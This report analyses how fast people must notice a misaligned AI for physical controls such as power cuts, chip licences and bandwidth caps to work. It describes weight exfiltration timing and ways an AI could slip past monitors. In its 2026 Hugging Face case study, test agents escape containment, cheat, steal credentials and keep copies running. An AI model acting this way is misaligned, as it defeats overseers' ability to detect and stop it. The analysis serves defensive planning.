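# Detection time in physical defences against misaligned AI

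## Why a physical stop depends on noticing in time

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and safety researchers worry most about those that also resist correction. Most defences against them are software, such as training methods, tests before release and filters on what the model writes. Physical controls act instead on the hardware, power, buildings, network links and supply chain that an AI depends on. An operator can cut the electricity to a data centre, a government can restrict who buys advanced chips, and a technician can unplug a network cable.

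Physical controls are slow by a computer's standards. Their supporters accept this because the things they act on also change slowly. An AI may plan and copy itself faster than any person can follow, but it cannot create a power station by planning alone, and people run the existing ones. On this view, humanity can defend itself without first building another AI as fast as the dangerous one. But somebody has to notice a problem before using the controls, and may have to notice it quickly. If only another AI can do that in time, the defence still relies on AI to detect the problem.

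### The case for physical controls

The most capable AI systems depend on hardware from a few suppliers. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the chips' specialised memory and the lithography machines that print their circuits. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature (Barnett, 2026). Most of the world's AI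 computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and electric power. A system that loses any one of these cannot function worldwide, though it might survive in one region. He concludes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if engineers build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, similarly argue that a superintelligence would not be all but omnipotent, because it would still operate within the constraints of computation, information theory and physics.

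That argument is strong while the AI sits in buildings that people can find, but much weaker once a copy has left. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors (GPUs), but that a single cluster of only a few can run it. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, take up about one terabyte for the largest openly available models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats security around the models as essential to most plans for a halt, because control could become impossible if the models spread.

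Once an AI has escaped widely, the remaining options for stopping it are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a globally distributed system. One option was to detonate nuclear weapons in space and destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse. By his estimate, covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and he doubted that the pulse would reliably disable computers inside buildings. He found a global internet shutdown and specialised hunter programs little more promising. A local physical stop is easier and less damaging, but it works only until the AI has spread.

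### The detection objection

A power cut is an alarm-triggered control, which means it does nothing until someone decides to use it. Nobody will black out a profitable data centre without a reason, so the switch gives no protection until someone has a reason to use it.

The best-known version of this objection is in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that a smarter-than-human AI would by default have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond. Cutting the power would achieve very little if, by the time the operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI already had code running elsewhere on the internet, smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers, or a refuge in a rogue state's data centre.

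This argument about superintelligence is coherent, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the AI conceals itself successfully. If an AI leaves no trace until its last move, even a fast alarm doesn't help. If it is merely very capable, it may make mistakes or leave odd records, and then the speed of noticing matters a lot. The supplement's second complaint, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that companies detected AIs planning to steal their own weights but found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the contrived set-up of the test. The record has since become more mixed. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents compromised the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

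Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a team may notice a problem and still not know whether it warrants one.

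Controls that are always on reduce the need to notice danger in time, but they don't remove it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone having to spot a specific danger first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an AI agent that writes code for a company. Critics object that the company might catch the agent scheming only after its code has reached a product. The answer is to hold every contribution until it passes review, so that nothing depends on how fast a person reacts. Even then, the company discovers some problems only after the code has gone in, and it must trace and quarantine everything the agent contributed since the last clean state.

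### The time condition

For any control that does wait for an alarm, three quantities decide whether it comes in time. Detection time runs from the first observable unauthorised act until someone or something able to respond recognises it as a problem. Response time runs from that recognition until the control has taken full effect. The time budget is the whole interval between the first observable act and the point of no return, the moment after which the control can no longer prevent the outcome it exists to prevent. The control succeeds only if

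detection time + response time < time budget.

The idea predates concerns about AI. The security writer Winn Schwartau set it out in the article *Time-based security explained* (1998) and in his 1999 book *Time Based Security*, which has a chapter on "The PDR Security Formula" (protection, detection and reaction). In Schwartau's formula, a system is secure if P > D + R, where P is the time a barrier holds, D is the time it takes to detect an attack and R is the time it takes to react.

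Schwartau illustrates this with a jewellery shop. The plate glass breaks at one hammer blow, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within about a second. The alarm system then takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and 20 more to dispatch a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. Even with the fastest response, the robbers have 121 seconds with the jewels. Schwartau calls this interval exposure. He recommends that network managers also assume P is zero, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold.

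Nuclear security engineers use a related rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states in its technical guidance on protecting nuclear sites that only delay after an intruder is first detected helps the response. If a door in an area without sensors holds someone up for a day, it adds a day to both the time budget and the detection time, so the response gains no time. Likewise, obstacles that slow an AI where nobody is looking don't help a control that is triggered by an alarm.

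An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a model starts sending its weights out of a data centre in small pieces. The last piece will leave after 72 hours, which is the point of no return for cutting the power there. An engineer notices the odd traffic in a routine review after 96 hours, and the shutdown takes another six hours.

| Change | Detection | Response | Total | In time? |
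|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 hours | 6 hours | 102 hours | No |
| Halve the response time | 96 hours | 3 hours | 99 hours | No |
| Respond instantly | 96 hours | 0 hours | 96 hours | No |
| Halve the detection time | 48 hours | 6 hours | 54 hours | Yes |

Money spent on a faster switch is wasted in this case. Even an instantaneous one fires a day after the copy has gone.

In ordinary computer security, defenders have often noticed intruders too late. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) credits Schwartau with the idea that security depends on timely detection. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches up to 2016 for cases of hacking and malicious software. Only 150 records gave an exact time to discovery. The average was about 198 days and the shortest was ten hours, and defenders found roughly a third of the breaches within 60 days.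 Very few records also gave the time at which data left the victim's network. In the four that allow a numerical comparison, the data left before the breach was discovered, which shows that detection can take longer than the theft itself. In one of these cases, the data left after two months and discovery took a year. These are old records of human intruders and include only breaches that became public, so the averages don't predict detection times in a watched AI data centre.

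The delay can also come from the response, as in the case Farhang and Grossklags open with. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked his own plane and was heading for Geneva. Detection therefore took no effort, but the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

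### What noticing consists of

Detection time is the sum of several delays that call for different remedies. The IAEA counts detection as complete only when someone has assessed the cause of an alarm and judged that it indicates malicious activity. Camera footage of an intruder therefore doesn't count as detection until someone has watched it and recognised the threat.

The first step is sensing, in which some instrument or log registers the act. For an AI, the evidence might be a record of outgoing traffic, an unexpected program on a server or a change in power use. If the act leaves no trace in the data people collect, the later steps never start. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a clean evaluation does not prove that there will be no such act to detect later.

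Someone then has to sort the real alarms from the false ones. At nuclear sites, wildlife, vegetation and weather can affect the rate of nuisance alarms. At a data centre, a scheduled backup can trigger one because, like exfiltration, it moves a lot of data to another building. The more nuisance alarms a team receives, the longer a real one waits to be checked.

Judging what a real alarm means can take longer still. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Everyone knew that an attack was under way, but they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that responders can order a precautionary shutdown based on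 warning signs, before they understand the cause. Some of these shutdowns will turn out to be unnecessary.

Last, the judgement has to reach a person who can act on it. Schwartau allows an average of two minutes to notify the staff on duty and five for them to get to where they can act, and he admits that the five minutes are generous. Notification alone, he writes, can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from five o'clock on a Friday to nine on a Monday. He counts these delays as reaction time, but this report counts them as detection time, which lasts until someone able to respond knows. The total is the same either way, but a plan that leaves the delays out of both could underestimate it by up to 64 hours.

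Plans for stopping a rogue AI tend to start after someone has detected the threat. Vermeer's analysis assumes that the government has already determined the AI to be an imminent and catastrophic risk. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, grades containment from isolating one facility, through shutting down cloud regions and networks, to switching off critical infrastructure. It expressly leaves detection and verification out of scope, which is reasonable for one paper. But he also maintains that response should still work when detection works poorly, though he concedes in a footnote that some incidents could move faster than human decisions and be very hard to detect in time for certain measures. His automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges, remove the wait for a human decision, but they still need a measurable condition to trigger them.

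Gruetzemacher also suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than minor ones. This is plausible once the damage is visible, but less so during what he calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable system has escaped its operators' control but has not yet built up a presence elsewhere. Cutting the power would help most during this period, when there may be little damage to see.

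AI companies have started to use AI to fill this gap. Axios describes a system at OpenAI in which an AI monitor reads another model's reasoning and flags suspected misbehaviour to staff, who can then pause the activity. If only a monitor of this kind can notice misbehaviour in time, we can trust the physical switch no more than we trust the monitor. Does fast detection therefore require trusting defensive AI? And which controls, if any, have a time budget long enough for human-speed watching, in which people read the signals themselves and judge them over minutes to months?

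## Working out how much time each physical control allows

The general form of the detection objection, that physical controls help only after someone has noticed a problem, is true of a power cut but too strong for a locked server room, which keeps people out whether or not anyone suspects anything. Whether the objection applies to a chip that stops working when its licence runs out depends on who has grounds to refuse the next licence.

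| Kind of control | Examples | What happens while nobody notices anything |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm-triggered | Cutting power, halting a workload, disconnecting a network, shutting down the internet, electromagnetic pulse | The AI keeps running |
| Always-on | Limits on chip factories and exports, locked server rooms, caps on outgoing data | The limit stays in force |
| Default-off | Chips that need a renewed licence | The chips stop unless someone renews the licence |

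### Limits that are already in force

Always-on controls protect people before anyone knows there is a danger. If a developer cannot buy enough advanced chips to train a very large model, nobody has to work out whether that model would have been dangerous. A cap on outgoing data slows a theft of model weights even if no one has noticed the theft.

These limits sometimes fail, and someone then has to notice. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, said that smugglers were already getting AI chips past US export controls and that the trade could grow significantly. Finding smuggled chips differs from catching an AI as it misbehaves, because investigators can look for shipments, buildings and purchase records, and the buyers need time to install the chips and train a model on them.

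An always-on control can also come too late. A ban on making new chips does not affect the chips that data centres already hold. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis note that the effect of a worldwide halt to chip production depends on how soon governments can start it. In 2025 they cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years. Governments would have to start the ban before enough chips exist to build the dangerous system, without waiting for an alarm.

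### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

The CNAS researchers proposed that every high-performance data-centre chip should contain a security module, a protected circuit that checks whether the chip has a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Without a current licence, the module would block the chip from operating.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a version that would be harder to bypass. He would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each chip and put each in charge of some minor but essential job, such as routing data left or right. Every block keeps a usage allowance, which works as follows:

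1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its job.

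An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. He chose a design that stops by default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

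The length of the licence determines the response time. If the authoriser renews a 30-day licence on Monday and learns of a problem on Tuesday, the chip can run for another 29 days. A refusal at a random moment would take effect after 15 days on average, compared with half a day for a daily licence. Shorter licences are therefore safer, but Petrie suggests a validity of, for example, several days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. He measures the allowance in operations rather than hours, so a lightly used chip could keep running past the planned period.

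Petrie mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as possible authorisers, but leaves open how they should decide. Their decision rule determines whether the control still depends on detection. If the authoriser renews every licence unless someone objects, the chip depends on detection as much as an ordinary power switch does. If the authoriser demands fresh evidence each time, such as a completed inspection, the chip stops when that evidence is missing, even if nobody has caught the AI misbehaving. An AI could still pass the inspection by hiding what it does. Even with automatic renewal, the chips would stop if a crisis cut off the authoriser, whereas a power switch does nothing until someone reaches it.

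These chips are still mostly a proposal. According to CNAS, leading chip companies already sell products with many of the necessary functions, such as the mechanism that keeps unauthorised applications off an iPhone. But the manufacturers did not typically design these functions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats protection against tampering, potentially by states, as an open problem. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave hardware-based monitoring and restriction their lowest grade for technological readiness, which is for measures without a working prototype.

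CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Getting chips with that security into enough data centres could take about four more years. Firmware updates, which change the basic software on a chip, could add an early form of licensing to exported chips sooner, but Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it.

Location checks, which would let officials verify where a chip is to detect smuggling, are no further along. Barnett and his colleagues gave them the lowest grade too, although they saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses gaps in the draft Chip Security Act, a US bill to keep advanced chips away from adversaries. The draft did not specify how officials would verify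 a chip's location if someone had compromised its secure hardware, or what they would do about users who sent false location signals.

### Working backwards from the harm

For a control that does wait for an alarm, planners can calculate the longest detection time they can afford.

1. Name the outcome that the control should prevent, such as a working copy of the model on someone else's computers.
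2. Trace the steps that lead to it.
3. Mark the first step that somebody could observe, and the point of no return for this particular control. The interval between the two is the time budget.
4. Subtract the response time. What remains is the longest tolerable detection time.

Planners have to repeat this calculation for each control, because the same incident can have several points of no return. Once a copy of the AI runs elsewhere, cutting the power at the original data centre cannot stop it, but cutting the network at the new site might still keep it from spreading further. If the result for a control is negative, no alarm is fast enough, and planners need a faster response, a longer time budget or a control that doesn't depend on an alarm.

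The response time is easy to underestimate because a stop order can arrive and still fail. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries to a model of an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The agent might have started other programs that keep running after the operators stop it. It might have moved to a machine that they don't know about, or automated systems might already have picked up its harmful output. The response time runs until the operators have dealt with all of this.

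Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long used a version of this procedure. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre with more than 30 years of experience in designing and evaluating such protection, defines the critical detection point as the last place on an intruder's path where the remaining delay exceeds the time guards need to respond. Analysts count only the chance of detecting the intruder by that point. A later alarm may help guards catch a saboteur on the way out, but the damage will be done. As under the IAEA's rule, delay before detection does not count. The same principle appears in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *M5-C* (2025), a set of training slides on protecting research reactors.

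The same analysis works for an AI agent that is stealing its own weights. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Hours left until the copy is complete | Chance that staff recognise the problem at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads files unrelated to its task | 30 | 30% |
| It gathers the weights in one folder | 20 | 40% |
| It starts sending them out | 8 | 50% |
| It has sent half of them | 4 | 90% |

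Suppose that the operators need six hours to shut the system down. The critical detection point is then the start of the transfer, with eight hours left. The chance that staff recognise the problem by that point is one minus the chance that they miss it three times:

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79, or 79 percent.

The best detector doesn't raise this chance, because it goes off two hours too late. If the operators cut their response time to three hours, the fourth detector counts as well and the chance rises to 98 percent. If they take ten hours, only the first two detectors count and it falls to 58 percent.

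Multiplying these chances assumes that the detectors fail independently. That assumption is optimistic if the AI knows how the detectors work, since one trick might then defeat them all. In the model company, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from AI developers' public documents, coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

### How fast model weights can leave

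The time available to detect a theft of model weights depends mostly on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. If a hypothetical model's weights occupy two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, sending them at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the operator caps outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days.

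| Outgoing connection | Full transfer | Time left for detection if a shutdown takes six hours | Time left for detection if a network cut takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | None | 4.3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 18.3 days | 18.5 days |

On the fast connection, a six-hour shutdown would fail even if someone noticed the first stolen byte. A daily chip licence could fail too, since the copy might be complete before the licence ran out. A ten-minute network cut would work, but only if somebody recognised the theft within about four hours, at any time of day or night. On the capped connection, an engineer who reviews the traffic once a week would have at least two chances to catch it. The cap is always on, and it slows the theft enough for people to use a control that depends on an alarm.

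These budgets are upper limits, because the thief may not need the full files. Storing each number in four bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts its size to a quarter. The transfer then takes 1.1 hours on the fast connection and 4.6 days on the capped one. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic on every route out of the building, since an AI with ten separate connections at 10 megabits per second each could finish ten times sooner. The cap does not stop a person from carrying the files out on a disk.

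How restrictive a bandwidth cap is depends on what the data centre is for. If a token, the word fragment that language models read and write, takes about four bytes, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens a second, or about 6,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. A company could probably accept this limit at a site where it trains and tests models. A popular chatbot has far more users, and images and video would use up the allowance quickly. The operator of a public service would therefore have to keep the weights behind a slow internal connection and let only the answers through a fast one.

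### Shutting down the internet or its electronics

Once copies have spread around the world, responding can take longer than almost any plausible time budget allows. Vermeer examined measures for this situation for RAND. He left out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre, though he suggests authorities might well prefer them when they can identify specific targets.

He considers three ways to shut down the internet. The first uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone networks withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these networks simultaneously, and many of them are abroad. Other networks' monitoring systems would also detect the disruption and probably reverse it or filter it out automatically.

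The second way is to disable the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. This is more practical, since 12 organisations run the system's 13 root servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after a day. Even an order carried out instantly and perfectly therefore has a response time of about 24 hours. In that time, an AI with a one-gigabit connection could send out five full copies of the two-terabyte model. It might also bypass the system by using numerical addresses directly.

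The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, by one count, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but he considers complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale. Any internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine by other means, without the internet to coordinate their work.

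The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space takes effect almost immediately, but covering a large area would take longer. Vermeer estimates that about 150 detonations would be needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's land at high strength, and the atmosphere has to recover between them for an unknown length of time. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike. Negotiating with them beforehand to prevent this would lengthen the response time, at a stage when the AI may already be spreading.

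### Matching inspections to slower dangers

Other dangers develop over months, which gives people time to inspect. The IAEA works on this principle when it checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its planners start from the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time should roughly equal conversion time. The calculation assumes that the state already has the secret facilities, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

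The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives timeliness goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium that needs much more processing. These goals only approximately match the time needed to convert each material for use in a weapon. Plutonium already in metal form takes about seven to ten days to convert, so a state could finish well within the one-month goal.

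When an inspection is late, the inspectors don't know whether anyone has cheated. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017) explains that failing to meet the inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. An alarm-triggered control leaves the system running despite this uncertainty, whereas with a default-off control the authoriser could withhold the next chip licence until the inspection had taken place.

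For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a developer needs to turn diverted chips into a dangerous model. Inspectors should be as pessimistic as the IAEA and assume that the developer already has the training code, the data and a building with enough electricity. They should therefore measure this time from when the chips disappear.

### Hidden data centres and chip factories

A secret chip factory, or fab, is the easier of the two to catch. Building one and bringing it into full production usually takes years, and it needs specialised machines from very few suppliers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological obstacle to watching for new fabs. They also think outsiders could confirm that a known fab had shut down by checking satellite images and its electricity use.

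A data centre can be ready much sooner, especially if the developer installs the chips in an existing building. Barnett and his colleagues give periodic inspections their top grade as well, but inspectors can only visit the sites they know about. The grades measure whether the technology exists, not the chance of finding a hidden site.

That chance can be built into the calculation. If watchers have a probability *p* of discovering the site in any given month, and *n* months remain after subtracting the response time, the chance that they find it in time is

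1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a secret data centre takes 12 months to build and another three to train the model, while a secret fab takes 36 months to build and another 12 to produce enough chips. In both cases, governments need four months to confirm the discovery, agree on what to do and close the site. This leaves 11 months to find the data centre and 44 to find the fab. All these figures are invented, including the monthly chances of discovery.

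| Chance of discovery each month | Data centre found in time | Fab found in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 59% |
| 5% | 43% | 90% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |

The longer time budget for fabs makes a large difference even if watchers are no better at spotting fabs than data centres, and they probably are better, because a fab needs more unusual equipment. Human-speed watching therefore looks reasonable for fabs. Whether it is reasonable for data centres depends on the monthly chance of discovery, which is very hard to estimate because any sites that stayed hidden are missing from the record.

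The monthly chance of detection also depends on the size of the site. A stolen copy can run on a few chips in a room that needs no distinctive building or power line, so watching for construction would be a poor defence against a model that has already escaped. Defenders would need to stop it before the weights leave, and they may have only hours to do so.

### Slowing the AI to fit its overseers

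Operators can also lengthen the time budget by slowing the AI down. Carlucci and colleagues derive three requirements from hazard H-6, an AI that works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene. SC-6a in effect requires that overseers be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before it is complete. If the AI has outpaced them, SC-6b requires the company to notice the gap and either throttle the AI (limit how fast it acts) or buffer its outputs (hold them until the overseers catch up). If harm has already occurred, SC-6c requires the company to halt the AI, audit what it did and close the gap before restarting it.

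Throttling slows the AI's steps, so the same detection time uses up less of the budget. Buffering lets the AI work at full speed but delays the point of no return until after the check. It suits output such as computer code, which does nothing until someone uses it. It suits live work less well, because an agent repairing a running server has to see the result of one command before choosing the next.

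SC-6b still requires the company to detect the gap in oversight, but not to judge whether the AI is misaligned. The company can measure the gap by comparing the number of actions waiting for review with how fast reviewers work through them. A tripwire could automatically slow the agent whenever the queue grew beyond a set length, without any AI judgement.

The practice that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct is far from SC-6a. Where developers' documents give a figure, human review begins about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, but some agents work for hours or a whole day without a break. An agent could complete the 4.4-hour transfer during such a run, before the 30 minutes had started. Some companies also block certain risky actions as they happen, which would help if the blocking system recognised the transfer.

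In the model company, human auditors look at only tens of agent sessions a week. If every session had to wait for them, the company could run only tens of sessions a week and would lose most of the benefit of its agents. Delaying only the dangerous actions would slow the agents much less. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and reviewers can check 60. Reviewing everything would cut the agent to a tenth of its speed. If only one action in 20 could do lasting harm, the reviewers would have 30 an hour to check and could keep up. But someone has to sort the actions correctly, and a misaligned AI has an incentive to avoid review by making a harmful action look routine.

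Commercial pressure also makes a throttle hard to maintain, because a company that slows its agents while competitors don't will be tempted to loosen the limit. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually, though they have not observed it inside a company. In their model, staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's restrictions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the agent produces more code for the same number of reviewers. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they let the AI outpace its overseers again.

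## How long noticing took in the incidents of 2026

To compare detection time with the time budget in a real incident, investigators need to know when the first observable act happened, when someone recognised it and when the point of no return passed. Companies rarely publish all three dates. The most detailed account so far concerns Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

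OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives many of the times to the minute. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got out through an internal package server from which they were allowed to fetch software. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat because they had inferred that its platform might hold the test's solutions.

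### Nearly eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on the package server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights on the server and scanned the research network | Responders investigated an alert and let the run continue |
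| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders investigated an alert, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
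| 19 July | Broke deeper into OpenAI's research systems | Responders investigated an alert and began to stop the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |

In May, people noticed the internet access almost as soon as it began. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Someone in the company had this information, but it did not reach them.

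On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up the network scan. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run. This judgement is unusually hard in a hacking test, because scanning a network is close to what the agents are there to do. OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

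The alert of 5 July came only after the agents had used the server so heavily that it stopped working. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs the agents had installed. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the message board. They treated the incident as a compromised server rather than a problem with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt server.

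OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. The agents triggered that alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, an attack that the company describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, on 17 July according to its own report or 16 July according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The alert led the two companies to connect the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face helped by replying that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

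### The time between each warning and the breach

If the control is to stop the test and the aim is to protect Hugging Face, the point of no return came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal information that included credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers.

| Event | Time left before the breach |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 46 days |
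| Alert about the network scan, 27 June | 14 days |
| Alert about the failed server, 5 July | 5.4 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 3.2 days |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | None (8.3 days too late) |

How long detection took depends on what counts as detection. If the internal team's observation counts, OpenAI detected the internet access on about the day it began and then had 46 days to act. If detection requires someone to see the agents' behaviour as a reason to stop them, it took 54 days, from 26 May to 19 July. The second definition is more useful for judging a control triggered by an alarm.

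If the renewed internet access on 8 July is treated as a separate incident, detection took 11.5 days, against a time budget of 3.2 days. Someone who checked the server's outgoing connections once a day would have had three chances to notice the access before the breach, if the logs showed those connections clearly. OpenAI claims that the AI monitor it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

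These figures suggest that the detection objection is right about the need to notice, but that noticing did not always have to be fast. Until 5 July, a weekly meeting would have been quick enough, provided that someone with the authority to stop the test heard about everything unusual there. After the restart, a weekly meeting could easily have come too late.

### How long it took to stop the agents

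The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also took control of the machine running the package server and created a new administrator account. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, though OpenAI does not say whether this slowed anyone down.

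By 20 July OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs, but it took longer to stop the models:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads of the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down a further checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family, which staff had identified only after the others.

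Carlucci and colleagues had warned that an agent might keep running on a machine its operators don't know about. In this incident, the operators overlooked a copy that, as far as anyone has reported, was not trying to hide. It may have been easy to miss because it handled little traffic.

Suppose that OpenAI had reacted to the earlier warnings at the speed it managed in late July.

| What OpenAI stops | Time this took in July | From the 27 June alert | From the 5 July alert | From the renewed internet access on 8 July |
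|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Up to 1.5 days | In time | In time | In time |
| The main model | About 6 days | In time | Narrowly too late | Too late |
| Every copy that staff later found | About 10 days | In time | Too late | Too late |

Stopping the test would have prevented this breach, because the agents broke in while taking it. The longer times matter for an AI that could carry on from any of its copies. The breach at Hugging Face was over by 19 July, and OpenAI might have worked faster if it had still had a breach to prevent. Even so, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every copy it knows of, although it can switch off its own hardware.

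### How fast the agents moved

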